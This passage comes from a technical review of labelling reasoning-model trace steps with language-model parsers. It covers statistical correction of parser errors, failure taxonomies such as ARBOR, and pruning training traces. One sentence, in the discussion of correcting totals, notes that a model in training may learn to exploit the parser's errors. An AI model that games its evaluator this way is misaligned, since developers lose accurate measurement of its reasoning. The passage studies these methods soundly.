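The equation for p given earlier is a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 epidemiology paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues extend it to any number of categories by inverting the whole confusion matrix. The correction works if the parser's error rates for each true type are the same in the reference sample and the full set of traces. The mix of types need not match, so a researcher can hand-label extra examples of a rare type.

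The correction fails in several situations:

- **Se and F are close.** With an Se of 0.40 and an F of 0.30, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one point in the observed share becomes ten points in the corrected one.
- **The observed share is below F.** The corrected share is then negative, a sign that the estimate of F may not fit these traces.
- **The parser never reports the type.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that an observed rate of zero can't be corrected at all. Only independent human labels can show whether the type is absent or the parser is missing it.
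- **The units differ.** The same paper warns against combining a detection rate measured on one unit with a share measured on another. The share of traces in which the parser finds at least one check can't replace its Se for individual steps.
- **There are many types.** With eight types, the matrix has 56 separate rates to estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest merging rare categories.

In their simulation with six categories and 200 labelled items, the correction lowered the estimate for a category with 250 true members from a raw 312 to 265. For another category with 300 true members, it lowered the estimate from a raw 322 to 280, which is almost as far off in the other direction.

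Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small labelled sample with machine predictions for a much larger set, without assuming anything about how the machine makes its errors. For a share, the procedure is simple:

1. Have the parser label all the traces.
2. Draw a random sample of steps and label them by hand.
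3. Subtract the parser's share in the sample from the human share.
4. Add the difference to the parser's share for all the traces.

Suppose the parser labels 33.3% of all steps as Propose. In a sample of 200 steps, it labels 68 as Propose (34.0%) and a person labels 63 (31.5%). The corrected share is 33.3 + (31.5 − 34.0), or 30.8%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the procedure above that multiplies the parser's shares by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 0 uses only the hand labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original procedure. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate even if the parser is biased, and a well-chosen one gives an estimate at least as precise as one from the hand labels alone.

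The hand-labelled steps must come from the same population as the remaining steps. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the predictor must be independent of the data used for the estimate. A team therefore can't base the estimate on traces it used to develop its prompt, which rules out the reference labels for *ARBOR*.

The table compares the methods on the Propose gap, assuming 200 randomly chosen hand-labelled steps per model, a very large number of machine-labelled steps, and an Se of 0.85 and an F of 0.10 for both models. The real margins would be wider because steps from the same trace resemble one another.

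| Method | Expected gap | 95% margin | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser's labels, uncorrected | 10.8 points | Close to 0, but around the wrong value | No labelling errors |
| Hand labels only | 14.4 points | ±8.2 points | Random sample |
| Inverted confusion matrix | 14.4 points | ±8.2 points | Same error rates in the sample and the full set |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 14.4 points | ±5.8 points | Random sample not used to develop the parser |

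With this parser, inverting the matrix gives no more precision than using the 200 hand labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found something similar with real data from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers. None of the seven judge models they tested on it was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, although a small judge model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Inversion is most useful when a team already has a reference sample with a different mix of types, because the other two methods would then be biased.

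Baumann and colleagues' results also support using hand labels. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human labels with uncorrected machine labels. Two correction methods also reduced false positives, one of them to the intended 5%, but they missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of that increase occurs because the corrections widen the margins of error to allow for wrong machine labels, whereas the uncorrected analysis treated every machine label as correct.

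### Error rates from one model applied to another

Reference samples often come from a single model, as in *ReasoningFlow* and *ARBOR*. Correcting other models' results with error rates measured on that one model can be worse than not correcting them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a language model grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate but scored 12.7 points lower in the grading. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

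The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers (Se − F = 0.09) than Qwen 2.5's (0.38). Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval extended more than 50 points in each direction. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval still excluded the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting Se − F for each model and the difference between the values, with a confidence interval. A clear difference means the models don't share the same error rates, but finding no clear difference doesn't make it safe to assume they do. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and there was no clear difference in Se − F, yet correcting both with shared error rates put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points. Applying this advice to step labels means hand-labelling some traces from every model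 in the comparison. If errors depend on length, Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest estimating separate matrices for short and long responses and combining the corrected results.

The margin should also include the uncertainty in the error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and estimated an Se of 0.871 and an F of 0.032 from 164 pairs. It then repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of whole papers and new values for the error rates. The same procedure would suit step labels, with whole traces sampled instead of papers. Some of the study's comparisons were between human reviewers, but the 164 pairs included none of these, so the paper describes applying the error rates to them as plausible but untested.

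All these methods correct totals and leave the individual labels unchanged. In the rare-type example, a correction can recover the true share of 2%, but it can't identify which 18 of the 47 flagged steps are labelled correctly. Anyone who deletes or rewards individual steps therefore needs accurate labels. A model in training may also learn to exploit the parser's errors, which changes the error rates.

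### Repeating the analysis with another parser

How much a second parser adds depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer and between models that were both accurate. The two best available models may therefore be less independent as parsers than they seem.

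Two parsers can report different raw shares for the same traces. Suppose the true Propose share for DeepSeek-R1 is 31.1%. A parser with an Se of 0.85 and an F of 0.10 reports 33.3%, and a more cautious one with an Se of 0.70 and an F of 0.05 reports 25.2%. The useful comparison is between the corrected shares, which the team can compute by running both parsers on the same hand-labelled steps. If the corrected shares differ by more than their margins of error, at least one parser's error rates in the sample don't hold for the full set of traces.

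## Comparing models and locating failures in their reasoning

Once a parser has labelled a set of traces, most studies start with two summaries. The first is each type's share of the steps or tokens. The second is a transition table, which gives the probability of moving from one type to each of the others:

P(j | i) = Nᵢⱼ ÷ Nᵢ

Nᵢⱼ is the number of times a step of type j directly follows a step of type i, and Nᵢ is the number of steps of type i that have a next step. The 18 × 25 trace, with sentence 6 labelled as backtracking, has five deductions. Three are followed by another deduction, one by backtracking and one by the answer, so the deduction row of the table is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

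In *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025) treat such a table as a memoryless machine, in which the next step's type depends only on the current one. So after a backtracking step, the chance of a new deduction is the same whether the model has abandoned one approach or ten. They chose this for simplicity and say a machine with memory might be more accurate.

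Labelling rules can also create patterns in the table. When labelling, the team allows initialization, the type for interpreting the question, only at the start of a trace. If a model restates the question halfway through, that step gets a different label, so the table can't show a return to initialization.

### How reasoning models divide their effort

The clearest comparisons in ThinkARM are between closely related models. Li, Fan and colleagues labelled 15 models' answers to the same 100 competition problems, including Phi-4 with and without reasoning training and Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off. The table gives each step type's share of the tokens. Implement covers carrying out a chosen approach, and Explore covers tentative ideas.

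| Type | Phi-4 | Phi-4-Reasoning | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 4.9% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Analyze | 15.7% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Plan | 6.7% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Implement | 64.1% | 37.5% | 65.8% | 36.9% |
| Explore | 0.2% | 11.6% | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| Verify | 4.3% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Monitor | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Answer | 3.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
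| Average tokens | 1,316 | 9,957 | 2,649 | 12,931 |

Reasoning models can spend more tokens on calculation even when the share of Implement falls. Phi-4-Reasoning spends 3,734 tokens on Implement, compared with 844 for Phi-4, and 1,151 on exploration, compared with 3.

Exploration separates reasoning models from non-reasoning models better than any other step type. It takes up 9% to 14% of the tokens in all seven reasoning models with visible traces, and less than 3% in all five non-reasoning models. Implement is less reliable because its share is 40.8% for GPT-4o, not far above DeepSeek-R1's 36.4%. The other three models, including o1-mini and o3-mini, are reasoning models that hide their traces. Their final answers contain less than 1% exploration, but this is weak evidence about their hidden reasoning.

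Li, Fan and colleagues also report that small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 keep its distribution of step types. Their shares of each type are similar to DeepSeek-R1's, but so are those of reasoning models in general. Phi-4-Reasoning is closer to DeepSeek-R1 than the three distilled models are. Its differences from DeepSeek-R1 across the eight types add up to 9.9 points, compared with 12.3 to 14.5 for the distilled models. The shares therefore don't show that distillation passes on anything specific to the teacher.

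The shares also depend on the problems. On 50 school mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode spent 55.9% of its tokens on verification, compared with 10.5% on the competition problems. DeepSeek-R1's share was slightly lower on the school problems, at 8.2% compared with 10.2%. Comparisons of how much models check their work therefore need to specify the task.

### What transitions add

Li, Fan and colleagues used mutual information to find sequences typical of reasoning models. It measures how much the presence or absence of a sequence in a trace helps identify which group of models the trace came from. The highest-scoring sequence was Explore followed by Monitor, and the reverse order also scored near the top. They conclude that reasoning models alternate between exploring and assessing their progress, while other models move straight towards a solution.

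Two problems weaken the evidence for this. All ten of the top sequences contain Explore, which non-reasoning models hardly use, so the result partly repeats the finding about shares. The score also reflects only whether a sequence occurs at least once, and a trace of 10,000 tokens has many more chances to contain it than one of 1,000. Comparing the Explore rows of the two groups' transition tables would avoid both problems.

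A second analysis used 500 traces from five reasoning models to predict whether the answer was correct. The predictors were trace length, the share of each type and the frequency of each transition. In the fitted model, a positive coefficient means that a feature goes with correct answers:

- Explore followed by Monitor: +0.41
- Explore followed by Analyze: +0.31
- Explore followed by Answer: −0.41
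- Explore followed by Verify: −0.45
- Share of exploration: −0.54

Li, Fan and colleagues suggest that successful traces follow exploration with reflection or further analysis, and that verifying an idea too early is associated with wrong answers. But their predictors don't include problem difficulty. Hard problems probably lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers, which could make the coefficient on exploration negative even if exploration does no harm.

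Labelling errors could also affect the interpretation, which depends on the contrast between Monitor and Verify. On the hand-labelled sentences, GPT-5 correctly labelled 72% of the Monitor steps and mislabelled another 12% as Verify. If it makes this mistake more often in one group of traces, part of the contrast could come from the parser.

Trace length is another predictor that is easy to misread. Longer traces were associated with wrong answers in this analysis (−0.36), while Shahariar and colleagues associate them with higher accuracy on competition mathematics. These results can both be true because Shahariar and colleagues compared three models. A stronger model may write more on every problem, while each model also writes more on the problems that are hard for it.

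Step types can also show what a model loses when its developers train it to write less. Li, Fan and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with three versions trained for shorter reasoning. One method, L1, cut the average trace by 75% and verification by 85%. Arora and Zanette's method cut the trace by 46% and verification by 53%. Since L1's traces are less than half as long as those from Arora and Zanette's method, it isn't clear whether L1's larger cut in verification comes from the method itself or from how far it shortened the traces.

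### Checks and unused errors

Links between steps let readers see what a check refers to and whether an error matters. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues used the links in their 1,260 traces to compare models by triplets of a step type, a link and the step type it leads to. For example, a reasoning step with a "verify" link to a plan marks the start of a check.

Reasoning models have very similar triplet frequencies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was only 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.083 between the non-reasoning models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The type of task made more difference than the model. In science traces, for instance, models more often reached the same answer a second time by another route.

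Traces contained an average of 19.1 checks on intermediate steps and 6.1 checks on the final answer. Looking for checks only after the first complete answer would therefore miss about three-quarters of them.

Many of these checks may have been useful. When a model explicitly corrected a step, 84% of the replacements were right, compared with 64% of the originals, and the replacements contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% compared with 5%). But most of the steps the models "corrected" were already right, at least according to the language model that judged them.

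Comments such as "Looks good" and "This seems off" also give some indication of whether a step is correct. In the mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% for an uncertain comment and 45.6% for a negative one. A negative comment is therefore a reason to recheck a step, but not enough to count it as an error.

The share of errors that never reach the final answer varies widely between models.

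| Model | Unused errors, AIME | Unused errors, GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (non-reasoning) | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (non-reasoning) | 33.7% | 39.0% |

The overall figure of 79.6% for reasoning models is the unweighted average of the six values in the first three rows. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, and about 95% of those errors come from the science questions. DeepSeek-V3's 90.0% on AIME shows that a high share of unused errors isn't unique to reasoning models.

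To see whether missing links had inflated the figures, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues inspected 30 unused errors by hand. Three had been counted as unused only because the parser missed a link. In the rest, the model had usually changed its approach, corrected the step or rejected the assumption behind it. With 30 cases, the true rate of missed links could be from about 2% to 27%.

The team also relabelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1. The share of unused errors hardly changed, at 89.7%. But the errors that did reach an answer led mostly to wrong answers under the original labels and mostly to right answers under the new ones. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore more secure than any claim about how the remaining errors affect the answer.

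### When a change of approach is a failure

Researchers use *underthinking* to mean giving up on a line of reasoning that could still have worked. A label such as backtracking can't identify it, because the model could write the same backtracking sentence whether the plan it drops is sound or flawed. In the 18 × 25 example, the model drops its plan to split 18 into 10 and 8, although correcting one multiplication would have given 450. If it had wrongly split 18 into 10 and 7, dropping the plan would have been sensible.

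Repetition and errors are both hard to identify from a sentence alone. A sentence may repeat an earlier result in new words, or reuse earlier words for a different purpose. A false statement may be a mistake or a deliberate assumption in a proof by contradiction. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the model has established, what it has assumed and which options remain open.

*ARBOR* keeps that record. Li, Wang and colleagues apply it to ZebraLogic, PlanBench and the 24 Game, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. It processes each step as follows:

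1. The parser assigns an operation and a payload.
2. A program called the engine finds the part of the tree that the step refers to. It prefers anything the step names explicitly, and otherwise picks the best match near the point where the model is working.
3. The engine updates the tree. Each node holds a result or hypothesis, together with everything established on the path leading to it.
4. Task-specific checks test whether a derived fact follows from the node's contents and the rules, whether a correct solution is still reachable from the node, and whether a proposed answer is correct.
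5. Detectors compare the step with the tree as it stood before the step, and flag a failure if one of eleven definitions fits.

Only the first stage uses a language model. The rest is deterministic, so the same labels always produce the same tree and the same failures. The check for whether a solution is reachable differs by task. For ZebraLogic, it uses the puzzle's only solution. For the 24 Game, it tests whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, and for PlanBench it runs a planning program.

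### A ZebraLogic trace

One of Qwen3-8B's traces shows how this works. At step 66, the model splits the puzzle into two cases, and four later events look different once the tree is available:

- **Step 86:** The model leaves Case 2 while it can still lead to the solution. This is underthinking.
- **Steps 87 and 88:** The model derives again, in new words, what it had established at step 68. This is repetition.
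- **Step 90:** The model derives something that contradicts the assumption of Case 1. This is an unsupported deduction.
- **Step 113:** The model switches again, but it has just ruled out Case 1 at step 112. The switch is justified.

Since the puzzle has only one solution, Case 2 was the right case all along.

Methods that rely on wording or score each step in isolation make errors on this trace. A keyword search wrongly treats steps 86 and 113 alike because both contain words that signal a switch. A process reward model, which scores the correctness of individual steps, misses the contradiction at step 90 and flags the correct retraction at step 112. A text-similarity measure matches step 88 to a recap of the clues at step 53 instead of to the result that step 88 repeats.

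### Eleven kinds of failure

The table shows how strongly each failure is associated with wrong answers and wasted tokens in 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. An odds ratio above 1 means that traces with the failure are more likely to end in a wrong answer than traces without it of the same length on the same task. The last column gives the median share of a trace's tokens in the stretch of reasoning that starts with the failure. For an abandoned branch, that stretch lasts until the model returns to the branch or the trace ends.

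| Failure | What the model does | Odds ratio | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | | |
| Re-Derivation | Derives a result again after working on others | 0.98 | 0.3% |
| Derive-after-Prune | Derives from a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.66 | 0.4% |
| Redundant Re-Verification | Rechecks a result although nothing relevant has changed | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| Subgoal Churn | Sets a subgoal again without having made progress on it | 1.28 | 0.3% |
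| **Underthinking** | | | |
| Branch Abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still work | 1.07 | 20.8% |
| Subgoal Abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 | 46.7% |
| Post-Answer Attempt | Keeps searching or rechecking with a correct solution in hand | 0.08 | 0.7% |
| **Unsupported deduction** | | | |
| Premature Finalization | Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 10.12 | 4.9% |
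| Infeasible Derivation | Derives something its results don't permit | 2.90 | 2.6% |
| False Rejection | Rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 0.87 | 37.5% |
| False Verdict | Records a check result that its own results contradict | 1.70 | 0.4% |

Two of the odds ratios follow largely from the definitions. Premature Finalization requires an unacceptable answer, so it tends to occur with wrong answers. Its odds ratio falls to 2.11 when the count includes only commitments that the model later revised. Post-Answer Attempt requires a correct solution, which makes a correct final answer much more likely.

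Infeasible Derivation is more informative. In the 24 Game, such a step lay on the path to 65% of wrong answers but only 1% of correct ones. The models' own checks rarely help. The first later check caught 5% of these steps on ZebraLogic, 24% in the 24 Game and 31% on PlanBench. In most other cases, the model never checked the step.

These results also support the finding in *ReasoningFlow* that most errors do not feed into the final answer. Depending on the task, only 6% to 14% of infeasible derivations lay on the path to that answer. *ARBOR* uses different tasks and judges steps by explicit rules, so the agreement is unlikely to result from one parser missing links between steps.

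Li, Wang and colleagues examined 441 traces that ran out of tokens on questions the model had finished in another attempt. They estimated that removing all the repetition would have let only 2% of these traces finish. Truncated traces used 56% of their tokens on lines of reasoning that could no longer reach a solution, compared with 43% in completed traces.

### What the expert reviewers confirmed

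Four language-technology researchers reviewed 422 cards, each showing a flagged step and the steps around it, and judged whether the flagged step was the stated failure. Some cards came from *ARBOR* and others from simpler methods set to flag about the same share of tokens.

| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | *ARBOR* | 64% | 37% |
| | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
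| | Text similarity | 62% | 45% |
| Underthinking (abandonment) | *ARBOR* | 32% | 71% |
| | Switch words | 27% | 62% |
| Post-Answer Attempt | *ARBOR* | 77% | 87% |
| | Similarity after the answer | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported deduction | *ARBOR* | 78% | 80% |
| | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| | Low token confidence | 11% | 11% |

The reviewers confirmed underthinking in 14 of the 44 steps flagged by *ARBOR* and 12 of the 44 flagged by switch words. With so few steps, the true precision could plausibly be 20% to 47% for *ARBOR* and 16% to 42% for switch words, so the review doesn't show that *ARBOR* is better at finding underthinking.

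The low precision may partly reflect how hard it is to tell from the text whether an abandoned line was still workable. The reviewers couldn't tell on 11 abandonment cards. After seeing the relevant part of the tree and the program's verdict, they decided nine of the 11, agreeing with the program on seven. But seeing the verdict may have influenced them, and most of the rejected cards weren't among the 11.

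Text similarity did about as well as the tree at identifying repetition. The reviewers defined repetition more broadly than *ARBOR*, which doesn't count restating a result as deriving it again. One reviewer judged 21 of the 45 restatements they saw to be repetition.

The process reward model did much worse, though the comparison is uneven. *ARBOR* has access to the rules and the solution, while the reward model gets only the text. The reward model also comes from work on mathematics, and two of the three tasks are logic and planning problems. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also found that 24% to 51% of the errors process reward models flagged in the long traces they studied were plans or reflections, which can't be right or wrong.

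The recall figures are probably too high for every method, because they count only failures that at least one method flagged. Each card also had only one reader, so the review does not measure how often two experts would agree.

Results from the full set of test traces are stronger evidence against using switch words to detect abandonments. Half of the switches flagged this way left a line of reasoning that could no longer reach a solution. Only 3.3% of the flagged steps were abandonments as *ARBOR* defines them, and these made up a quarter of all abandonments. Penalising a model for words such as "Alternatively" would therefore discourage justified changes of approach about as often as premature ones.

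### Predicting a failure from the steps before it

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether a sequence of operation labels is enough to predict when a model is about to abandon a workable line of reasoning. They trained one classifier on the full tree and another on only the preceding operation labels and the position in the trace. Each had to distinguish steps where a failure occurred from similar steps where it could have occurred but didn't.

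Each classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen comparison step. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. For Branch Abandonment in the 24 Game, the labels reached 0.81 and the tree reached 0.91, which means the labels misranked about one pair in five and the tree about one in eleven.

The tree for a trace with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12 shows where the model abandoned a workable approach. The model wrote that 12 × 2 is 24 and tried to make 2 from 1 and 7, leaving out the 8. It opened a new idea, added nothing to it for two steps and never judged whether it worked. Then it turned to 12 − 8 = 4. The 12 × 2 approach could still have worked, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. The model typically abandoned an approach at such a point, when it had opened an option but neither developed nor judged it.

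The advantage doesn't extend to every failure. Both classifiers scored 0.87 for Post-Answer Attempt, and for Redundant Re-Verification the tree classifier scored 0.83 and the label classifier 0.81. These results come only from the 24 Game. On ZebraLogic and PlanBench, the tree classifier's scores were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, and the team had no result for Branch Abandonment on either.

### Where the method applies

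*ARBOR* needs a task with a checkable answer and a finite set of possibilities, so that a program can check whether a line of reasoning is still workable. That rules out open-ended questions, mathematical proofs and most work by AI agents. All the traces come from Qwen3 models, and nearly all the results come from the 8B version. In a smaller comparison with the 1.7B and 32B versions, all eleven failures appeared at every size, and the rate of Branch Abandonment didn't fall with model size.

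The method is also hard to use while a model is still working on a problem, because a program that can identify which lines of reasoning still lead to a solution has in effect solved the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training a small predictor on the failure labels and using it to decide when to intervene. It could discourage the model from switching lines only while the current one has not yet been judged, or stop the model once it has found and checked a complete solution. They haven't tested either intervention, so it is unknown whether fewer flagged failures would mean more correct answers or shorter traces.

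## Selecting and pruning training examples by step type

Supervised fine-tuning passes on a teacher model's reasoning habits along with its answers, so developers can try to change how a student model reasons by editing the traces it learns from. Once a parser has labelled the steps, developers can drop whole traces that contain too much of an unwanted type, or keep the traces and cut individual steps.

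Dropping traces tolerates more parser errors, because the parser only has to rank the traces. Suppose two traces have 200 steps each, and backtracking makes up 20% of the steps in one and 10% in the other. The parser finds 85% of the backtracking steps and mislabels 10% of the other steps as backtracking. If its errors are random, it will put the two traces in the wrong order less than 1% of the time. Systematic errors are still a problem. For example, a parser that treats "Perhaps" as a change of approach would make the developers discard traces for their wording.

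When developers cut steps from a trace, a single wrong label can spoil the example. If the parser mistakes a deduction for a redundant check, the deduction is removed, and later steps use a result that the student never sees derived. To avoid this, developers need accurate labels and boundaries, and a record of which steps depend on which. Cutting off the end of a trace is easier because no later steps can depend on what was removed, and the parser only has to get one position right.

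### Two teachers and the same 500,000 problems

Li, Xi and colleagues studied why one teacher's traces make better training data than another's. They collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b on the same roughly 500,000 mathematics problems, and trained four student models on each teacher's traces. The table shows each student's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

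| Student | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students trained on DeepSeek-R1's text learned to predict it more closely than those trained on gpt-oss-120b's text learned to predict theirs, but they solved fewer problems. They still solved fewer with longer training and a higher limit on output length.

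To look for a cause, the team had DeepSeek-V3.2 label the steps in both teachers' traces on 100 of the problems. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained 25,978 steps and gpt-oss-120b's contained 11,316. As mentioned earlier, 33.3% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were Propose, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. Deduce made up 62.0% and 74.6%, respectively, and Verify and Backtrack together made up less than 5% for each teacher.

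The probability that one Propose step directly followed another was 0.53 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for gpt-oss-120b. Li, Xi and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 often moves from idea to idea without working any of them out. But a model that proposes more will also have more consecutive proposals. If the proposals were scattered at random, the probabilities would be about 0.33 and 0.23. The observed values are 1.6 and 1.5 times as high, so the proposals cluster to a similar degree in both sets. The labels are therefore stronger evidence for a higher share of proposals in DeepSeek-R1's traces than for a different arrangement of them.

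The teachers' different wording may account for some of this gap. The labelling prompt makes this more likely, because it lists "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" as key signs of Propose, and "Thus" and "So" as key signs of Deduce. In an example from a student model, the parser labelled "Perhaps at x = 0, but y = -4, not on rotated" as Propose, although the model rejects the idea in the same sentence. Human experts agreed with 92.5% of the labels on 200 steps, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each teacher.

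### Deleting steps and filtering traces

The team then deleted 10% of the steps in every trace at random and retrained the students. Accuracy fell much more with gpt-oss-120b's traces than with DeepSeek-R1's, where it barely changed and sometimes rose. The same contrast appeared for Qwen3-8B when they deleted 20% or 30%. This test uses no type labels, so labeling errors can't affect it. It supports the view that DeepSeek-R1's traces contain more redundant text, but it doesn't show that the proposals are the redundant part, since restated results would also make a trace less sensitive to missing steps.

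To save compute, the team then filtered DeepSeek-R1's traces with two proxies instead of step labels. One was the number of extra steps compared with gpt-oss-120b's trace on the same problem:

(DeepSeek-R1 steps − gpt-oss-120b steps) ÷ DeepSeek-R1 steps

This is 0.57 for traces of 260 and 113 steps, the averages in the labelled sample. The other was the share of steps with branching words such as "Perhaps". The table shows average accuracy after training on different selections. The last column uses an output limit of 96,000 tokens, and the others use 32,000.

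| DeepSeek-R1 traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| All but the 20% with the most extra steps | 58.4% | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| All but the 20% with the most branching words | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| The half with the fewest branching words | 59.6% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| The half with the most branching words | 56.2% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
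| All but the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

The two halves give the cleanest comparison because they are equal in size and share no traces. The half with fewer branching words did better by 2.4 to 5.3 points.

Dropping the longest traces lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the gains don't come from shorter examples. The longest traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which a student model needs to train on. Counting extra steps partly avoids dropping those problems, because it compares two traces on the same problem.

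These gains don't directly test the parser's labels. DeepSeek-V3.2's labels on a small sample suggested that branching was harmful, and the team then tested this with step counts and keywords. The keyword filter could have worked even if many of the labels were wrong. The parser's prompt also included some of the same keywords, so agreement between the labels and the filter would be only weak evidence that the labels are accurate. A direct test could label a smaller training set in full, filter one copy by labels and another by keywords, and compare the students trained on each. With 5,000 traces, that would mean labelling about 1.3 million steps.

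Filtering also closed less than half of the gap between the teachers. Qwen3-8B gained at most 2.2 points from filtering, compared with 5.3 points from switching to gpt-oss-120b's traces. Either the filters miss much of the harmful branching, or the teachers differ in other ways that matter.

### Cutting after the first correct conclusion

In *STOP*, Xu and colleagues use labels to decide where each training trace should end. Their students are two models that already write long traces, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a Llama model of similar size. The method has five stages:

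1. The student answers each of 1,000 mathematics questions several times, and the team keeps a correct trace of intermediate length.
2. A program splits the trace at sentences that open with words such as "But", "So" and "Alternatively".
3. Gemini-2.5-Flash labels each step as exploration, verification, backtracking, clarification or conclusion.
4. Gemini then judges whether each conclusion answers the question or only supports later reasoning, and whether it matches the known answer.
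5. A program cuts the trace after the earliest conclusion that answers the question correctly, and the student trains on what remains.

The labelling cost less than $20. The table shows the students' accuracy before training and after training on three versions of their own traces, with average output tokens in brackets.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Full traces | Cut at random | Cut at first correct conclusion |
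|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 36.7% (10,848) | 53.3% (9,784) | 23.3% (8,069) | 46.7% (7,716) |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 90.1% (1,311) | 91.2% (1,174) | 88.4% (1,003) | 91.1% (946) |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 87.8% (3,678) | 87.6% (2,989) | 81.8% (1,992) | 86.8% (2,118) |
| Llama, AIME 2024 | 43.3% (11,855) | 60.0% (9,948) | 23.3% (5,170) | 40.0% (9,555) |
| Llama, GSM8K | 84.0% (1,535) | 82.2% (1,514) | 80.7% (784) | 83.2% (920) |
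| Llama, MATH-500 | 87.9% (3,413) | 82.2% (3,322) | 74.0% (1,628) | 87.7% (2,168) |
| Mean accuracy | 71.6% | 76.1% | 61.9% | 72.6% |

Some figures in the paper's running text differ from these and match a later repeat of the experiment instead.

Cutting at the first correct conclusion reduced output by an average of 32.5% and left mean accuracy slightly above where it started. Full traces gave the best mean accuracy, but that lead comes entirely from AIME, which has only 30 questions. On the other two benchmarks, the students trained on cut traces did slightly better on average.

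Random cuts did much worse. Many of them probably fall before the model has found the answer, so the student learns to stop before finishing the work. This shows that a cut should come after the answer, but not that it has to come right after the first correct conclusion. Cutting at a random point after that conclusion would test this, but the team didn't try it.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the parser. This time mean accuracy was 76.2% with the cut traces and 72.5% with the full traces, reversing the earlier order. Full traces need no labels, so changing the parser can't explain why their score fell from 76.1%. Llama's AIME score after training on full traces fell from 60.0% to 40.0%, a difference of six questions. Scores evidently vary a lot from run to run. The average over the two runs is 74.3% for full traces and 74.4% for cut ones.

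The token saving was much steadier, at 32.5% with one parser and 32.1% with the other, even though the parsers disagreed on most of the cuts. In the traces that both parsers labelled, Gemini kept 57% of the text and DeepSeek kept 62%. The saving therefore doesn't seem to depend on finding exactly the right step.

The choice of traces affected accuracy far more than pruning did. Training Qwen on full traces written by DeepSeek-R1-0528 lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 87.8% to 27.8%. Training it on pruned versions of those traces instead gave 54.0%, still far below its original accuracy. The training setup limited each example to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off long traces before they reached an answer.

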